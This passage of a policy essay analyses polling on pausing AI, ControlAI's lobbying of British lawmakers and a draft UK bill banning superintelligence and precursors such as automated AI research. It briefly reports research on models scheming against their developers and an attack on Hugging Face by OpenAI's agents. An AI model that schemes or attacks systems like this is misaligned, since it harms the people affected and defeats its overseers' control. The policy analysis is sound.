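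Bryson Gillette also asked people to rate several policies one at a time. Support reached 73% for slow, heavily regulated development and 64% for an immediate pause until developers prove advanced AI safe. Among the lowest scorers on the quiz, the pause was the second most popular policy, but 39% of them also supported unrestricted development, which means some probably approved of opposite policies. People tend to say yes to a proposal they see on its own, so polls that force a choice are more informative.

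ControlAI's British polls have a similar weakness. The group's summary, *2025 Poll Results* (2025), does not print the questions, so readers cannot tell whether respondents had a milder option. YouGov surveyed 2,344 adults online for the group in January 2025. ControlAI reports that 60% supported prohibiting AI that could become smarter than humans, 75% supported prohibiting AI that could break out of its environment, and 73% favoured halting the "quick development" of superintelligence. An earlier YouGov survey for the group, reported in *Poll Reveals British Voters Overwhelmingly Favour Regulation* (2023), also found 60% in favour of public policy to prevent superintelligent AI from emerging. The wording may have changed, but the two results do not show that British opposition grew in the fifteen months between them.

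Two American polls from September 2026 show how much the question asked can affect the answer. Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, asked likely voters whether they supported or opposed a temporary pause on advanced AI together with a permanent ban on superintelligence, as in the Sanders and Casar bill. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reports that 68% were in favour and 25% against, with 63% of Republicans in favour. Later that month, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gave adults a choice of four views on the pace of development. Only 30% wanted to stop developing powerful AI systems until someone can evaluate their safety, while 47% preferred to slow down.

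Support for a halt was less than half as high when people could choose a milder option. The comparison is inexact because the two polls also differ in other ways. "Powerful AI systems" may remind people of products they use, while "superintelligence" probably does not, and Data for Progress combined two policies in one question. But CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a similar pattern. YouGov interviewed 2,051 adults for CBS in mid-September, and most wanted to slow AI down, while very few wanted to stop it completely. Most also thought that the United States must develop AI faster than China, which is hard to reconcile with slowing down.

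Other polls from that month offered different choices. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) covers a survey by the research firm Public First for Politico, which offered a choice between a pause and continued development. Public First also asked the same question in Britain, Canada, France, Germany and Spain. irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), an article in Ukrainian, reports that between 45% and 51% chose a pause in each of the six countries. LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings* reports a British poll that separated people who wanted a pause from those who wanted to stop for good. Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, describes a poll that asked only about superintelligence, which it defined as AI smarter than humans at nearly everything.

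| Pollster | Sample, September 2026 | Choice offered | Result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data for Progress | More than 1,300 likely US voters | Support or oppose a pause on advanced AI plus a permanent ban on superintelligence | 68% support, 25% oppose | Common Dreams |
| Quinnipiac | US adults | Four views on the pace of development | 30% stop until safety can be evaluated, 47% slow down | Quinnipiac University Poll |
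| Public First for Politico | 2,064 US adults | Pause or continue | 48% pause, 31% continue, 22% don't know | The Blaze |
| Opinium for LBC | UK adults | What to do about the most powerful AI systems | 37% pause until there are stronger safeguards, 18% stop altogether | LBC |
| Bryson Gillette | 1,000 registered US voters | Companies building superintelligent AI | 58% oppose | Mousicos |

Most of this fieldwork followed weeks of alarming news about AI, and public concern may ease as the news fades. Even so, the polls make it very hard to argue that superintelligence has "strong public buy-in" today. It is less clear whether most people want a ban. The 58% who oppose companies building superintelligence did not have to say what the law should do about it, and none of the September polls both described the statement's proposal and offered slower development as an alternative. A politician who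 relied on the 68% figure could be surprised by how many of those voters would accept something short of a ban. In October, the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reported that 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, a view as consistent with support for pacing or regulation as with support for a ban.

### Criticisms and replies

Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, made the fullest case against the statement, and thezvi relays the argument that followed. Ball thought the text was easy to endorse only because it was vague, and said any concrete version "would not feel nice to sign". Tegmark replied that reformers were right to demand an end to child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that restrictions on child labour are much easier to put into practice.

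Ball has the stronger argument here. A legislature can define "child" by picking an age, which inspectors can then check. A law on superintelligence would have to rely on something measurable, such as computing power, that may not match what people object to. But his answer doesn't refute Tegmark's main point that people can reasonably agree on a goal before they agree on the means. The blogger Scott Alexander defended the statement on these grounds, arguing that if many people say openly that they oppose superintelligence, each of them learns that the others do too, and specific plans can come afterwards.

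The condition about safety worried Ball, who could not see how existing research would continue under a rule of "until proven safe". He said that he would have kept quiet if the statement had simply said "we shouldn't do this ever". Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed, was surprised, because he had assumed that FLI added the condition as a concession to people like Ball.

The White House adviser Sriram Krishnan endorsed Ball's criticism and called the text a "Stop AI" letter. Krishnan had also said that he did not expect even human-level AI soon, and thezvi pointed out that, if so, a ban on superintelligence would hardly affect AI development for years. That argument works only if lawmakers set the threshold close to superintelligence. MIRI's draft treaty sets it far lower, which would immediately stop a great deal of ordinary research. Ball and Krishnan were therefore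 right that a ban in practice could be much broader than the text people signed.

Ball's most serious objection was that preventing superintelligence would require a global organisation with what thezvi calls "essentially unchecked power". He argued that without worldwide coordination, somebody will build superintelligence soon after it becomes possible, but he thought such an organisation would be worse. Another participant, Simeon, replied that governments already ban technologies they consider unsafe without centralising power in this way. The newsletter's author denied that Ball's two options were the only ones, and added that anyone who thinks they are must defend building superintelligence as soon as possible, which is also an unappealing policy to sign.

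Simeon's examples show that a country can ban a product without becoming a tyranny. They are less convincing for an international ban, because one country that ignored it could defeat its purpose, and preventing that takes some form of international inspection. How much power the inspectors would need depends on the design of the treaty, and the statement does not describe one. Going without a ban also concentrates power, in whoever builds superintelligence first. In FLI's poll, 65% of Americans called this concentration of power a good reason not to build it.

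The celebrity signatures are easier to criticize, because neither Prince Harry nor Kate Bush has any special ability to judge whether people could control a superintelligence, and their names brought the statement much of its publicity. But FLI did not ask them for a technical opinion. Its executive director, Anthony Aguirre, complained that AI developers had never asked humanity "if this is OK", and on that question a singer's view counts as much as anyone else's. The Center for AI Safety saw another benefit in the breadth of the list, because critics had long dismissed worries about superintelligence for lacking mainstream scientific and public support. The scientists' names carry more weight on whether the technology can be made safe, though several hundred of them would still fall short of the consensus the statement requires.

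Ball said he would rather work on practical, incremental steps that improve the odds of a good outcome. thezvi welcomed such work but doubted it would be enough by itself, and saw no reason why a public statement should displace it.

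## How does ControlAI win over British parliamentarians?

While most signatories of the Future of Life Institute's statement have no vote on any law, ControlAI concentrates on people who do and approaches them one at a time. *The Direct Institutional Plan* sets out ControlAI's strategy in two steps. Campaigners first design policies against superintelligence and the technologies that lead to it. They then inform everyone with a role in the democratic process, from lawmakers and ministers to civil servants and journalists, and try to persuade each to take a position on those policies. ControlAI admits that the plan is obvious, and considers it a "massive failure of civic engagement" that nobody had genuinely tried it before.

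ControlAI wants countries to ban the deliberate development of superintelligence and to prohibit certain precursors, such as AI that automates AI research or hacks computers. Before running a system, companies would have to show that it will not use a forbidden ability, and developers of advanced AI would need a licence. Countries would adopt these rules individually, and pressure for a treaty would grow as more of them did so.

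A British ban alone would stop little. Luciana Berger, a member of the House of Lords who supports the campaign, told Ahmed that Britain relies completely on American and Chinese AI models. The ban would mainly serve as an example, so the plan depends on larger countries following it. ControlAI does not explain in its short description of the plan why the United States or China would do so.

### From a cold email to a signature

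ControlAI began with no contacts in Parliament. García Martínez, who leads the group's work with British parliamentarians, describes in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2025) how she started by looking for members with a known interest in AI. This was slow, and she got further by writing to people she had never met. If they did not answer, she wrote again, because a reply often depends on which email is at the top when a busy person checks their inbox. Nobody has been angry with her for this, and some have thanked her. At the end of a meeting, she tries to ask which colleague might also be interested.

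Few parliamentary offices have anyone with time to study AI, so parliamentarians have a good reason to accept a briefing. An MP typically has three to five staff, many of whom spend most of their time on constituency work, and some peers have none. García Martínez estimates that 80–85% of the parliamentarians she met were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using chatbots for simple jobs such as help with a speech. One staffer told her that ChatGPT was only good for chicken recipes, "and not even very good ones". A 45-minute briefing gave parliamentarians a chance to ask basic questions.

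García Martínez advises opening with the May 2023 statement on extinction risk and its list of signatories. An advocate who announces that AI could kill everyone has to prove it there and then, but the list shows that Nobel laureates and the heads of AI companies have said something similar. If a parliamentarian suspects the executives of exaggerating to attract investors, she points to Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google to speak about the risks, and to employees who were willing to give up valuable shares to do the same. The weakness of this opening is that it relies partly on the authority of company heads who disagree with ControlAI about the remedy and have not called for a ban.

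She then explains that developers grow AI systems rather than design them, a contrast MIRI also draws in its book. For evidence, she describes an experiment in which researchers found leading models capable of scheming, meaning they covertly pursued goals their developers had not intended.

The briefing also compares AI with other dangerous industries. Engineers must show that a bridge can carry several times its expected load, and drug companies must test a medicine before they sell it. García Martínez sets this out as a formal argument: AI is comparable to other high-risk sectors, those sectors follow strict safety standards, and therefore AI should too. This is a good argument for safety rules, but it doesn't justify a ban, because governments regulate those sectors without banning them. To support a ban, a lawmaker must also believe that nobody can make superintelligence safe, which is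 much more contested.

García Martínez judges a meeting by whether the parliamentarian does something that takes a little effort or risks a little of their reputation, above all signing ControlAI's campaign statement. She does not count praise, because parliamentarians are usually polite. By May 2025, one in three of the lawmakers she had met had signed the statement.

A year later the rate was about 48.5%, according to lgonza's largely favourable May 2026 assessment, *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*. The rate covers only people who did not already support the campaign when the meeting started. The improvement may come from practice, the reassurance of seeing colleagues' names on the list, or news about AI. These figures don't show how many parliamentarians ignored the emails, and those who agree to a meeting about AI risk are probably more sympathetic than those who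 don't, so the rate is a poor guide to how the rest of Parliament would respond.

Many signers seem to have signed without being persuaded in a meeting. ControlAI had held a little over 160 meetings by May 2026. Even if each was with a different person, a 48.5% success rate would produce only about 80 signatures, and the group had 125. The other 45 or so must have signed by email or before their meeting began. ControlAI may have reached them through colleagues, which would show that support can spread without its staff. Perhaps a third of the signers had therefore not heard the explanation when they signed.

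### How support grew

A second account, García Martínez's *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, divides the campaign into stages. The first ten supporters were the hardest to find, because each had to take a position that almost no colleague had taken. The number of supporters then grew steadily with the number of briefings until it reached about 40 or 50. After that, existing supporters began to introduce colleagues, meetings became easier to arrange, and growth sped up.

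Published counts fit her description until the end of 2025. If one in three of just over 70 briefings led to a signature, ControlAI had about 25 signers in mid-May of that year, plus any who signed without a meeting. TechRepublic's *UK Politicians Push for Tougher AI Controls* (2025) reported that the number had passed 100 by early December, or roughly 11 new signers a month. But at most 25 more signed over the next five months, or five a month. A copy of ControlAI's website from August 2026 still gave the number as "over 125".

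Signing had slowed, even as AI became much bigger news. ControlAI may have already recruited the most willing parliamentarians, or its staff may have moved on to asking for more than a signature. The published list of signers is also slightly shorter than the headline number. It contains 120 different people, one of them an MP listed twice: 44 MPs, 44 peers and 32 members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

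After signing, a supporter's next step is to speak publicly. lgonza counts 20 public statements about extinction risk from superintelligence that followed ControlAI's briefings. If each came from a different signer, 16% of signers have made one. García Martínez learned to prepare parliamentarians for this step. One interrupted her to ask what they could do, because they didn't want to "go home very aware and still not know what to do". She now suggests practical next steps earlier. She also keeps the arguments simple enough for politicians to repeat to constituents, since someone who can't explain a cause will avoid speaking about it.

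The last step is action in Parliament. The Labour MP Alex Sobel has gone furthest. He signed the statement, worked with ControlAI on an amendment about emergency shutdown powers, according to the group's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, and in September 2026 introduced the bill that ControlAI wrote. Eleven MPs co-sponsored the amendment, far fewer than signed the statement. Most campaigns have a similar drop, and one committed MP can matter more than dozens who only sign.

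### What letters from the public add

ControlAI also has an online tool that helps citizens write to their MPs. Its mailing list has more than 200,000 subscribers, about a quarter of them in Britain. lgonza reports that British subscribers have sent over 10,000 emails, and credits these with 5 to 10 signatures. That is one signature for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails, compared with nearly one for every two first meetings.

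The comparison slightly understates the value of the emails. They cost ControlAI almost nothing to send, and García Martínez thinks they made the subject more prominent and meetings easier to get. But they can't explain most of the recruitment. ControlAI tells visitors to its home page that lawmakers support the campaign partly because of "thousands of messages from people like you". That is true of a few signers, and the claim probably encourages more people to write.

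According to ControlAI, people can use the tool to call for legislation that prohibits the development of superintelligence, a stronger demand than the one in the statement. An MP may therefore respond to a constituent's request for a ban by signing a statement that does not mention one.

### What a signature proves

ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* is four sentences long. It first notes that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and the heads of AI companies have called extinction risk from AI a global priority, and praises specialised AI for its contribution to science, medicine and the economy. It then gives the warning about security and the request for "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems" described earlier.

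Signers assert that superintelligence would endanger security, but the sentence about extinction only reports what other people have said. Somebody who privately thought the risk tiny could still agree that they said it. Supporters of the campaign often describe the signers as having recognised the risk of extinction, which is strictly more than the text commits them to. Most signers probably do take extinction seriously, or they would not want their names beside the word.

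The closing demand is even milder, since a law that only required companies to test their models and report accidents would satisfy it. Labour promised before the election to legislate on the developers of the most advanced models, but had not published a draft bill by December 2025, as TechRepublic reported. A Labour MP who signs is therefore asking the party to keep its promise.

Signers have used this freedom. Viscount Camrose, Britain's first minister for AI, wants rules for systems that pose existential risks, with off-switches, ways to retrain a faulty model and independent oversight. Berger told Ahmed that success would mean serious investment in British AI, formal recognition of superintelligence as a security threat, and "guardrails". Neither set of measures is a ban, and Berger's wish for a stronger British AI industry could conflict with one, depending on what the industry built.

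Others want much more than the statement demands. Lord Hunt, a peer who signed it, calls for an international agreement to halt the work in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*. He argues that no country benefits from an arms race in which it might lose control of its own military systems. Another supporter proposed in LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) that Parliament outlaw the pursuit of superintelligence and have the government's AI Security Institute enforce the law. Camrose and Hunt signed the same four-sentence statement, so their signatures don't show which of their policies has more support.

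A signature shows that a politician was willing to appear publicly beside a warning about human extinction and wanted the law to do more about advanced AI. When García Martínez first showed the draft to some MPs and staffers, they told her that nobody would sign a statement containing the word "extinction". She kept the word in, and more than 100 people signed. ControlAI was right about this, and campaigners who soften their language to avoid sounding extreme could learn from it.

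But ControlAI softened the remedy. García Martínez says the statement was meant to raise awareness and build a coalition, and that she and her colleagues argued for prohibition later, once parliamentarians understood the problem better. Elsewhere she compares a policy to a building and says campaigners should protect the parts that hold it up but compromise on the windowsills. Miotti wrote in September 2026 that a worldwide prohibition is "the only way" to prevent the threat, which makes the ban essential by ControlAI's own reasoning. If that is true, many laws that would satisfy the statement would not remove the danger.

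ControlAI says on its website that it wants a ban, and any parliamentarian can look this up before signing, so this approach isn't deceptive. But the group's home page shows the number of supporters below the words "we can prevent this risk by prohibiting the development of superintelligent AI", so a visitor could easily conclude that 125 British lawmakers have endorsed a ban.

A letter to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, now gives a better measure of how many signers of ControlAI's statement would support a ban. Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that more than 70 MPs and peers, 15 of them former ministers, sent the letter on 11 September 2026, asking him to support Sobel's bill and seek an international agreement. ControlAI's statement had 93 signers at Westminster in May. If everyone who signed the letter had signed the statement first,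 about three-quarters of those 93 would have gone on to support a ban. The true share must be lower, because only four of the five letter signers Stan names appear on ControlAI's published list, and the fifth, Floella Benjamin, does not.

Even allowing for this, many parliamentarians who began with the milder text seem to have accepted the stronger one, so ControlAI can reasonably claim that its sequence works. But it doesn't deserve all the credit, because the letter followed the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which frightened people who had never met anyone from ControlAI. The right figure for support for a ban in the British Parliament is "more than 70".

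### Is the speed of recruitment exceptional?

lgonza compared ControlAI's record with eight other British campaigns and concluded that it was among the fastest and most efficient in recent political history. The assessment also recommends giving ControlAI more money. Its two authors belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that collaborates with ControlAI and trains volunteers in the Direct Institutional Plan. Some of ControlAI's staff founded Torchbearer, and ControlAI supplied part of the data and commented on a draft. The authors disclose all of this and invite criticism. Their figures are detailed enough for readers to check the conclusion, which turns out to depend heavily on whom they count.

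Between December 2024 and 5 May 2026, ControlAI had about three staff briefing British politicians and gained 125 signers. Ninety-three sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 sat in devolved legislatures. The assessment counts the period as 16 months and puts the rate at about 94 signers a year. This is slightly faster than the People's Pledge, which gathered 87 MPs in about a year for a referendum on European Union membership.

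But the People's Pledge figure includes only MPs, while ControlAI's also includes peers and members of the devolved legislatures, who have no vote at Westminster. Some of the other campaigns are even harder to compare. Greenpeace's Climate Vote collected pledges from voters, the Palestine Solidarity Campaign recruited local councillors, and Results UK counts membership of parliamentary groups over 40 years. The rates below use lgonza's totals for the campaigns that are easiest to compare.

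| Campaign | Lawmakers counted | Approximate time | Per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI, everyone | 125 | 16 months | 7.8 |
| ControlAI, Westminster only | 93 | 16 months | 5.8 |
| ControlAI, MPs only | About 46 | 16 months | 2.9 |
| The Big Ask (a climate change law) | 412 MPs | 42 months | 9.8 |
| People's Pledge (an EU referendum) | 87 MPs | 12 months | 7.3 |
| Zero Hour (a climate and nature bill), MPs and peers | 246 | 66 months | 3.7 |
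| Zero Hour, MPs only | 192 | 66 months | 2.9 |
| Net Zero Scrutiny Group (against net zero policies) | About 50 | 36 months | 1.4 |

ControlAI recruited supporters at Westminster more slowly than the People's Pledge, even with peers included. Among MPs alone, it recruited at less than half the speed of the People's Pledge and at about the same speed as Zero Hour, a small campaign with a mostly voluntary staff. Zero Hour's average also covers five and a half years, by which time it had presumably run out of easy recruits, while ControlAI's covers only its start. ControlAI's rate would be lower still if counted from its first briefings, which García Martínez dates to September 2024, three months before lgonza's period begins.

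MPs seem to be the hardest to win. They made up 42% of García Martínez's introductory meetings up to February 2026, or about 59 of 140, compared with 35% for peers and 22% for devolved members. Yet the published list has no more MPs than peers, and it has slightly more devolved signers than there were introductory meetings with devolved members. MPs answer to voters and party managers and decide whether a bill gets through the Commons, so the combined total understates the importance of their support.

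The claim about efficiency has a similar problem, because the data don't show whether ControlAI was more or less efficient than Zero Hour. lgonza divides ControlAI's 94 signers a year by three briefers and gets about 31 each. The same calculation for Zero Hour, with 45 signers a year and one or two people working on Parliament, gives between 22 and 45. If all staff count, the People's Pledge had many more signers per person than ControlAI, with 87 for four to six people against 94 for nine to fifteen. But some of ControlAI's employees worked on other countries, so this last comparison understates its efficiency.

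lgonza's best reply is that ControlAI had to introduce a new issue. When the People's Pledge began, voters and newspapers had argued about Europe for decades, and its directors knew Parliament well. Boris Johnson signed within ten days. Zero Hour started after Parliament had passed the Climate Change Act and declared a climate emergency. Before ControlAI's campaign, lgonza could find only one sitting legislator anywhere, the American congressman Ted Lieu, who had signed a statement on extinction risk from AI. A briefer who has to explain what superintelligence is will naturally collect signatures more slowly than someone whose audience already has an opinion.

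This is a fair point, and it makes ControlAI's results more impressive than they look in the table alone. But novelty also has advantages. Few parliamentarians had committed themselves to the other side, and the government had already promised some kind of law. In October 2011, by contrast, 81 Conservative MPs voted for an EU referendum against their party's orders. lgonza rates ControlAI's request as more demanding than the People's Pledge's, but this is hard to accept because ControlAI was asking a government to keep its own promise.

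ControlAI also started with more than lgonza suggests. The assessment lists existing public sympathy among the advantages ControlAI lacked, and notes that 61% of the public supported a referendum before the People's Pledge began. But ControlAI's own 2023 poll, described earlier, had found almost as much support for preventing superintelligent AI. ControlAI could use this support, though people probably held the opinion less strongly than their opinion of the EU, and García Martínez does take polls to meetings. She also had the 2023 statement, signed by Nobel laureates and chief executives, which few new campaigns can match.

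Winning over 93 members of the British Parliament in 16 months is a good record for a small group with an unfamiliar and alarming message, though not an exceptionally fast one. lgonza acknowledges that signatures are only one measure of success and that some parliamentarians might have reached the same view without ControlAI, but still calls ControlAI the main cause because lawmakers had spoken out so strongly only in Britain. But Britain had also hosted the first international AI safety summit in 2023 and set up a government institute to study the risks, either of which could have made its politicians more receptive. Better evidence comes from Canada, where ControlAI used the same method and more than 30 lawmakers have since backed its campaign.

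The two campaigns in lgonza's list that changed the most were the Big Ask, which led to the Climate Change Act of 2008, and the People's Pledge, which contributed to the Brexit referendum. Both backed their lists of MPs with broad public campaigning. The Big Ask persuaded around 200,000 people to write to their representatives, and many of its 412 supporting MPs only signed a parliamentary motion, which lgonza considers a low commitment. ControlAI has asked more of each signer but has far fewer voters behind it.

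### How much lobbying the campaign is up against

ControlAI's staff mostly meet backbenchers, while the AI industry has much better access to ministers. In official records from the last quarter of 2024 to the last quarter of 2025, lgonza found at least 530 meetings about AI between ministers and the industry or its supporters, compared with about one for ControlAI. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which leads on AI policy, had 314 meetings with the industry, about five a week, and none with ControlAI.

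These totals are not directly comparable, as lgonza says. More than 50 organisations held the 530 meetings, an average of about ten each. ControlAI specialises in meeting MPs, who do not have to disclose whom they see, so the records omit its 160 or so briefings and any that the industry gave to MPs. Several parliamentarians told García Martínez that technology firms often lobby them about the benefits of AI. The records also exclude informal contacts and meetings with ministers' special advisers, so the industry's real total is probably higher.

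Even a complete count of these meetings would not measure influence over superintelligence policy, because ministers meet companies for many reasons. A conversation about building a data centre, for example, has little to do with the risk of extinction. Meeting people with an interest in a policy is also part of a minister's job.

A fairer comparison is between the whole industry and everyone else who met ministers about AI. At the science department, lgonza reports 8.7 industry meetings for every one with anyone else. The figures differ slightly, because at that ratio 350 total meetings would include 36 with non-industry groups, but lgonza elsewhere gives 28. On either figure, Google and its subsidiary DeepMind, with 37 meetings, met the department's ministers more often than all the non-industry groups combined.

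ControlAI's plan includes the executive as well as legislators, and its staff have briefed the prime minister's office, but almost all the support it can point to comes from people outside the government. This matters because ministers control most of Parliament's time. Backbenchers and peers can ask questions, start debates and introduce bills, but private members' bills very rarely become law because Parliament gives them so little time, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

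## What would the British bill forbid, and how has Parliament responded?

The Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill would make it a crime to develop, deploy or operate superintelligence in the United Kingdom. Alex Sobel introduced it in the House of Commons on 8 September 2026, and more than 70 parliamentarians have asked the government to support it. According to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*, the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg helped the group write the bill.

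ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, a draft from May 2026 or earlier, has 42 sections. Section 3 defines superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage British security because it is able to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. The definition does not mention intelligence, so it might cover a specialised hacking program that could disable police communications but couldn't hold a conversation. A system that could defeat the army would count even if it always obeyed its operators.

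It would be hard to prove that a system meets this definition before it does any harm, because the only conclusive test is for it to defeat the authorities. Most of the draft therefore deals with precursors, which are steps towards superintelligence that officials can observe earlier. It divides them into three kinds:

| Precursor | What the draft names | What the law would do | Maximum penalty |
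|---|---|---|---|
| Resource | Compute, meaning the capacity of specialised AI chips | Make large suppliers record who uses it and report to the government | A civil penalty with no fixed limit |
| Skill | Hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology, all without real human direction | Make developers take precautions against improving these skills | A fine set by regulations, or up to life imprisonment for deliberate or reckless improvement |
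| Accelerant | Automated AI research | Forbid it | Life imprisonment, or a fine of up to 10% of turnover |

The draft does not limit how much compute anyone may use. The Home Secretary would have to name the precursors in regulations and could add others later. The Act would come into force three months after royal assent, but the draft sets no deadline for the first regulations, and the rules on precursors would have little effect without them.

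Section 7 creates two offences, one for people who intentionally work towards superintelligence and one for people who recklessly disregard the risk of developing it. The intentional offence includes work designed to "facilitate" superintelligence, such as deliberately improving a precursor skill. A developer could therefore commit it without wanting superintelligence. It would be no defence that the work was meant to bring benefits, followed a voluntary safety code or was secondary to other research. The ban would also apply to the government.

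Individuals could go to prison for life. Companies would face a fine of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. A company with a turnover of £20 billion could pay up to £2 billion, plus about £2.7 million for each day it carried on. Section 22 extends liability to anyone who took part, unless they can show that they had no such intention, could not reasonably have known and took all reasonable steps to avoid it. In principle, this exposes junior engineers to the same maximum sentence as directors, though a judge would have to consider how much control each of them had.

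Inspectors could enter offices and data centres and test AI systems without letting the company see the results. The Home Secretary could also order a company to stop an activity for up to six months at a time if one of its systems was close to endangering national security, even when the company had broken no rule.

Section 32 would require the Home Secretary to try to negotiate a worldwide ban. The minister would have to hold at least one ministerial meeting on the subject every six months, prepare plans in case someone builds a superintelligence anyway, and report to Parliament every year. The draft requires talks with the other members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) but leaves talks with China to the minister's discretion. The British ban would apply even if no other country agreed, and the draft sets no conditions for lifting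 it.

### A worked example

Suppose a company in London trains a general-purpose model, mostly on text and code, and rewards it for solving programming problems. The new model can break into a poorly defended test network on its own, which the company's previous model could do only with an expert's guidance.

This ability is a precursor skill under section 5, which covers breaking into computer systems "independently". A model can still have the skill if a person only supplies what it requests, but not if an expert has to direct each important step.

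The improvement must also be "material". Under section 13, the test is whether someone with expertise in evaluating AI would consider it a meaningful increase. The improvement in the example clearly meets this test, and most new frontier models probably would too. *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), a written statement to Parliament by the AI minister, cites government testing which found that the length of hacking tasks these models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. The newest models were improving even faster.

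Under section 7, the offence then depends on what the company intended. If it had trained the model on hacking exercises to make it better at hacking, it would have committed the intentional offence. But this company only wanted the model to program better, so prosecutors would have to show that the company was reckless.

They must first show a substantial risk that the company's work could develop superintelligence or help someone do so. Section 8 makes this easier. The court would presume such a risk because the model's hacking had materially improved. The presumption applies however good or bad the model is at hacking, so even an improvement from hopeless to poor could trigger it. The draft leaves unclear whether the company could rebut the presumption.

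Prosecutors would then have to show that the company failed to consider the risk properly, or went ahead when a reasonable developer with the same knowledge and resources would have stopped. This would depend largely on section 13, which requires developers to filter hacking material out of their training data, avoid rewarding the model for hacking, and manage other abilities likely to make it a better hacker. Ignoring a relevant precaution would be enough to establish recklessness unless there was evidence to the contrary.

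If the company had taken every precaution, the court would look at other evidence, such as whether it had ignored warnings or test results. Compliance would help the company but would not guarantee an acquittal. Its safest response would be to stop training as soon as the tests revealed the new ability and report itself under a scheme that section 23 requires the Home Secretary to create. If the company kept training and the court found this reckless, each day would count as a further offence.

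A conviction would expose the company and its staff to the penalties in section 17. The court would also have to confiscate relevant models, data and hardware, and normally destroy them. However, section 17 defines these items as ones connected with the development or use of "an ASI system". The company's model is not one, so the company could argue that it should keep the model that led to its conviction.

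The hardest part of complying would be separating programming ability from hacking ability, because the two overlap. A model that can find and repair a software flaw has much of the ability needed to exploit it. The Home Secretary would have to either restrict models' general programming ability or accept that their hacking ability will improve with it. The draft requires precautions "proportionate" to the risk but does not settle this choice. The choice would probably determine whether anyone could still train a leading general-purpose model in Britain.

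### Would it stop automated AI research?

At a hearing on 30 November, the prime minister read from a letter by the government's AI Security Institute (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). The institute wrote that AI companies "are now using AI to build their next models", and that there was evidence this was speeding up development.

Sections 6 and 14 would forbid some of this work. They apply to AI that carries out a substantial part of the research with "material autonomy", meaning that the AI determines or materially influences the aims, designs or methods, and no person has specified or approved them before each important stage. An engineer could probably still plan an experiment and have a model write the code, but a company probably could not have AI agents run experiments all night, choosing each one based on the results of the last.

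The wording is too broad because it defines the precursor as an "objective", so a company trying to build an automated researcher might break the law even while its staff still approved every step. It is also too narrow, because section 6 appears to accept cursory approval. For precursor skills, the draft disregards human involvement that is "nominal or perfunctory", but section 6 has no equivalent. An employee could approve a hundred experimental plans in an afternoon without reading them, and the company could claim that a person had authorised the work.

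Section 38 also covers only activities that take place in Britain to a substantial extent, which would include much of the research at Google DeepMind's London headquarters. An American company that automated its research entirely in California would commit no offence and could sell the resulting model in Britain, provided the model itself was not superintelligent. Developers could respond to the ban by moving their research abroad.

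### Is the bill surgical?

When Sobel introduced the bill, he told MPs that AI promised "vast benefits" but that superintelligent AI "is different", according to Pinsent Masons. This suggests that the bill would ban superintelligence and leave other AI alone.

That description is fair for most uses of AI. A system that reads X-rays or predicts the shape of a protein has none of the four precursor skills, and people could keep using today's chatbots. The Home Secretary would have to explain to Parliament why the precautions restrict no more than the identified risks require, and review that explanation at least every six months.

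Some of the skills are defined much more broadly than the danger they are meant to indicate. The skill of acquiring money includes the ability to control financial assets "independently" on a scale sufficient to buy services, which could describe an automated trading system. The definition of dangerous technology includes vehicles that can cause physical harm, so an AI that designed cars might be covered. Section 5 also requires that progress in a skill be a reasonable sign of approaching superintelligence. A court might use this requirement to exclude such cases, but a trading firm would prefer not to rely on that because the maximum penalty is life imprisonment.

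The clearest problem is in cybersecurity, where companies break into their clients' networks, with permission, to find weaknesses before criminals do. A company that trained an AI to do this better would be deliberately improving a precursor skill, and the benefits to its clients would be no defence. The ban also applies to the government, so the intelligence services could face the same problem. Britain could have to buy its best automated defences from abroad. An exemption for authorised security work would solve much of this, but it would also leave a legal way to train an AI that is very good at hacking.

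The bill is therefore precise in how it treats specialised AI, but not general-purpose models, whose abilities tend to improve together. ControlAI may intend this, because it believes that these models are the most likely route to superintelligence. But the bill could affect the next generation of ordinary AI products as well as superintelligence, which nobody has built.

### Mistakes in the draft

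Several cross-references in the May draft are wrong. Two subsections of section 6 refer to themselves, section 18 cites a subsection of section 14 that does not exist, and section 34 cites section 36 for a definition that is in section 35. A court could easily work out the intended references.

Two other mistakes are more serious. Section 20 sets the fine for breaking section 13(7), but 13(7) is the Home Secretary's duty to review the precautions. The offence of ignoring them is in 13(9), so on a literal reading it has no penalty of its own. The second mistake is in section 24, which gives whistleblowers immunity from prosecution "under this Part", meaning the part on enforcement, while the offences of developing superintelligence and its precursors are in earlier parts. An engineer who reported an illegal training run might therefore be safe from a charge of obstructing an inspector but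 not from a charge of having worked on the run.

ControlAI seems to have revised the text at least slightly before September. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) and Pinsent Masons both quote the definition of superintelligence with "capability" where the draft has "capabilities". The group may have corrected the cross-references at the same time. If not, a committee of MPs could do so quickly, provided the bill got that far.

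### Parliament before the bill

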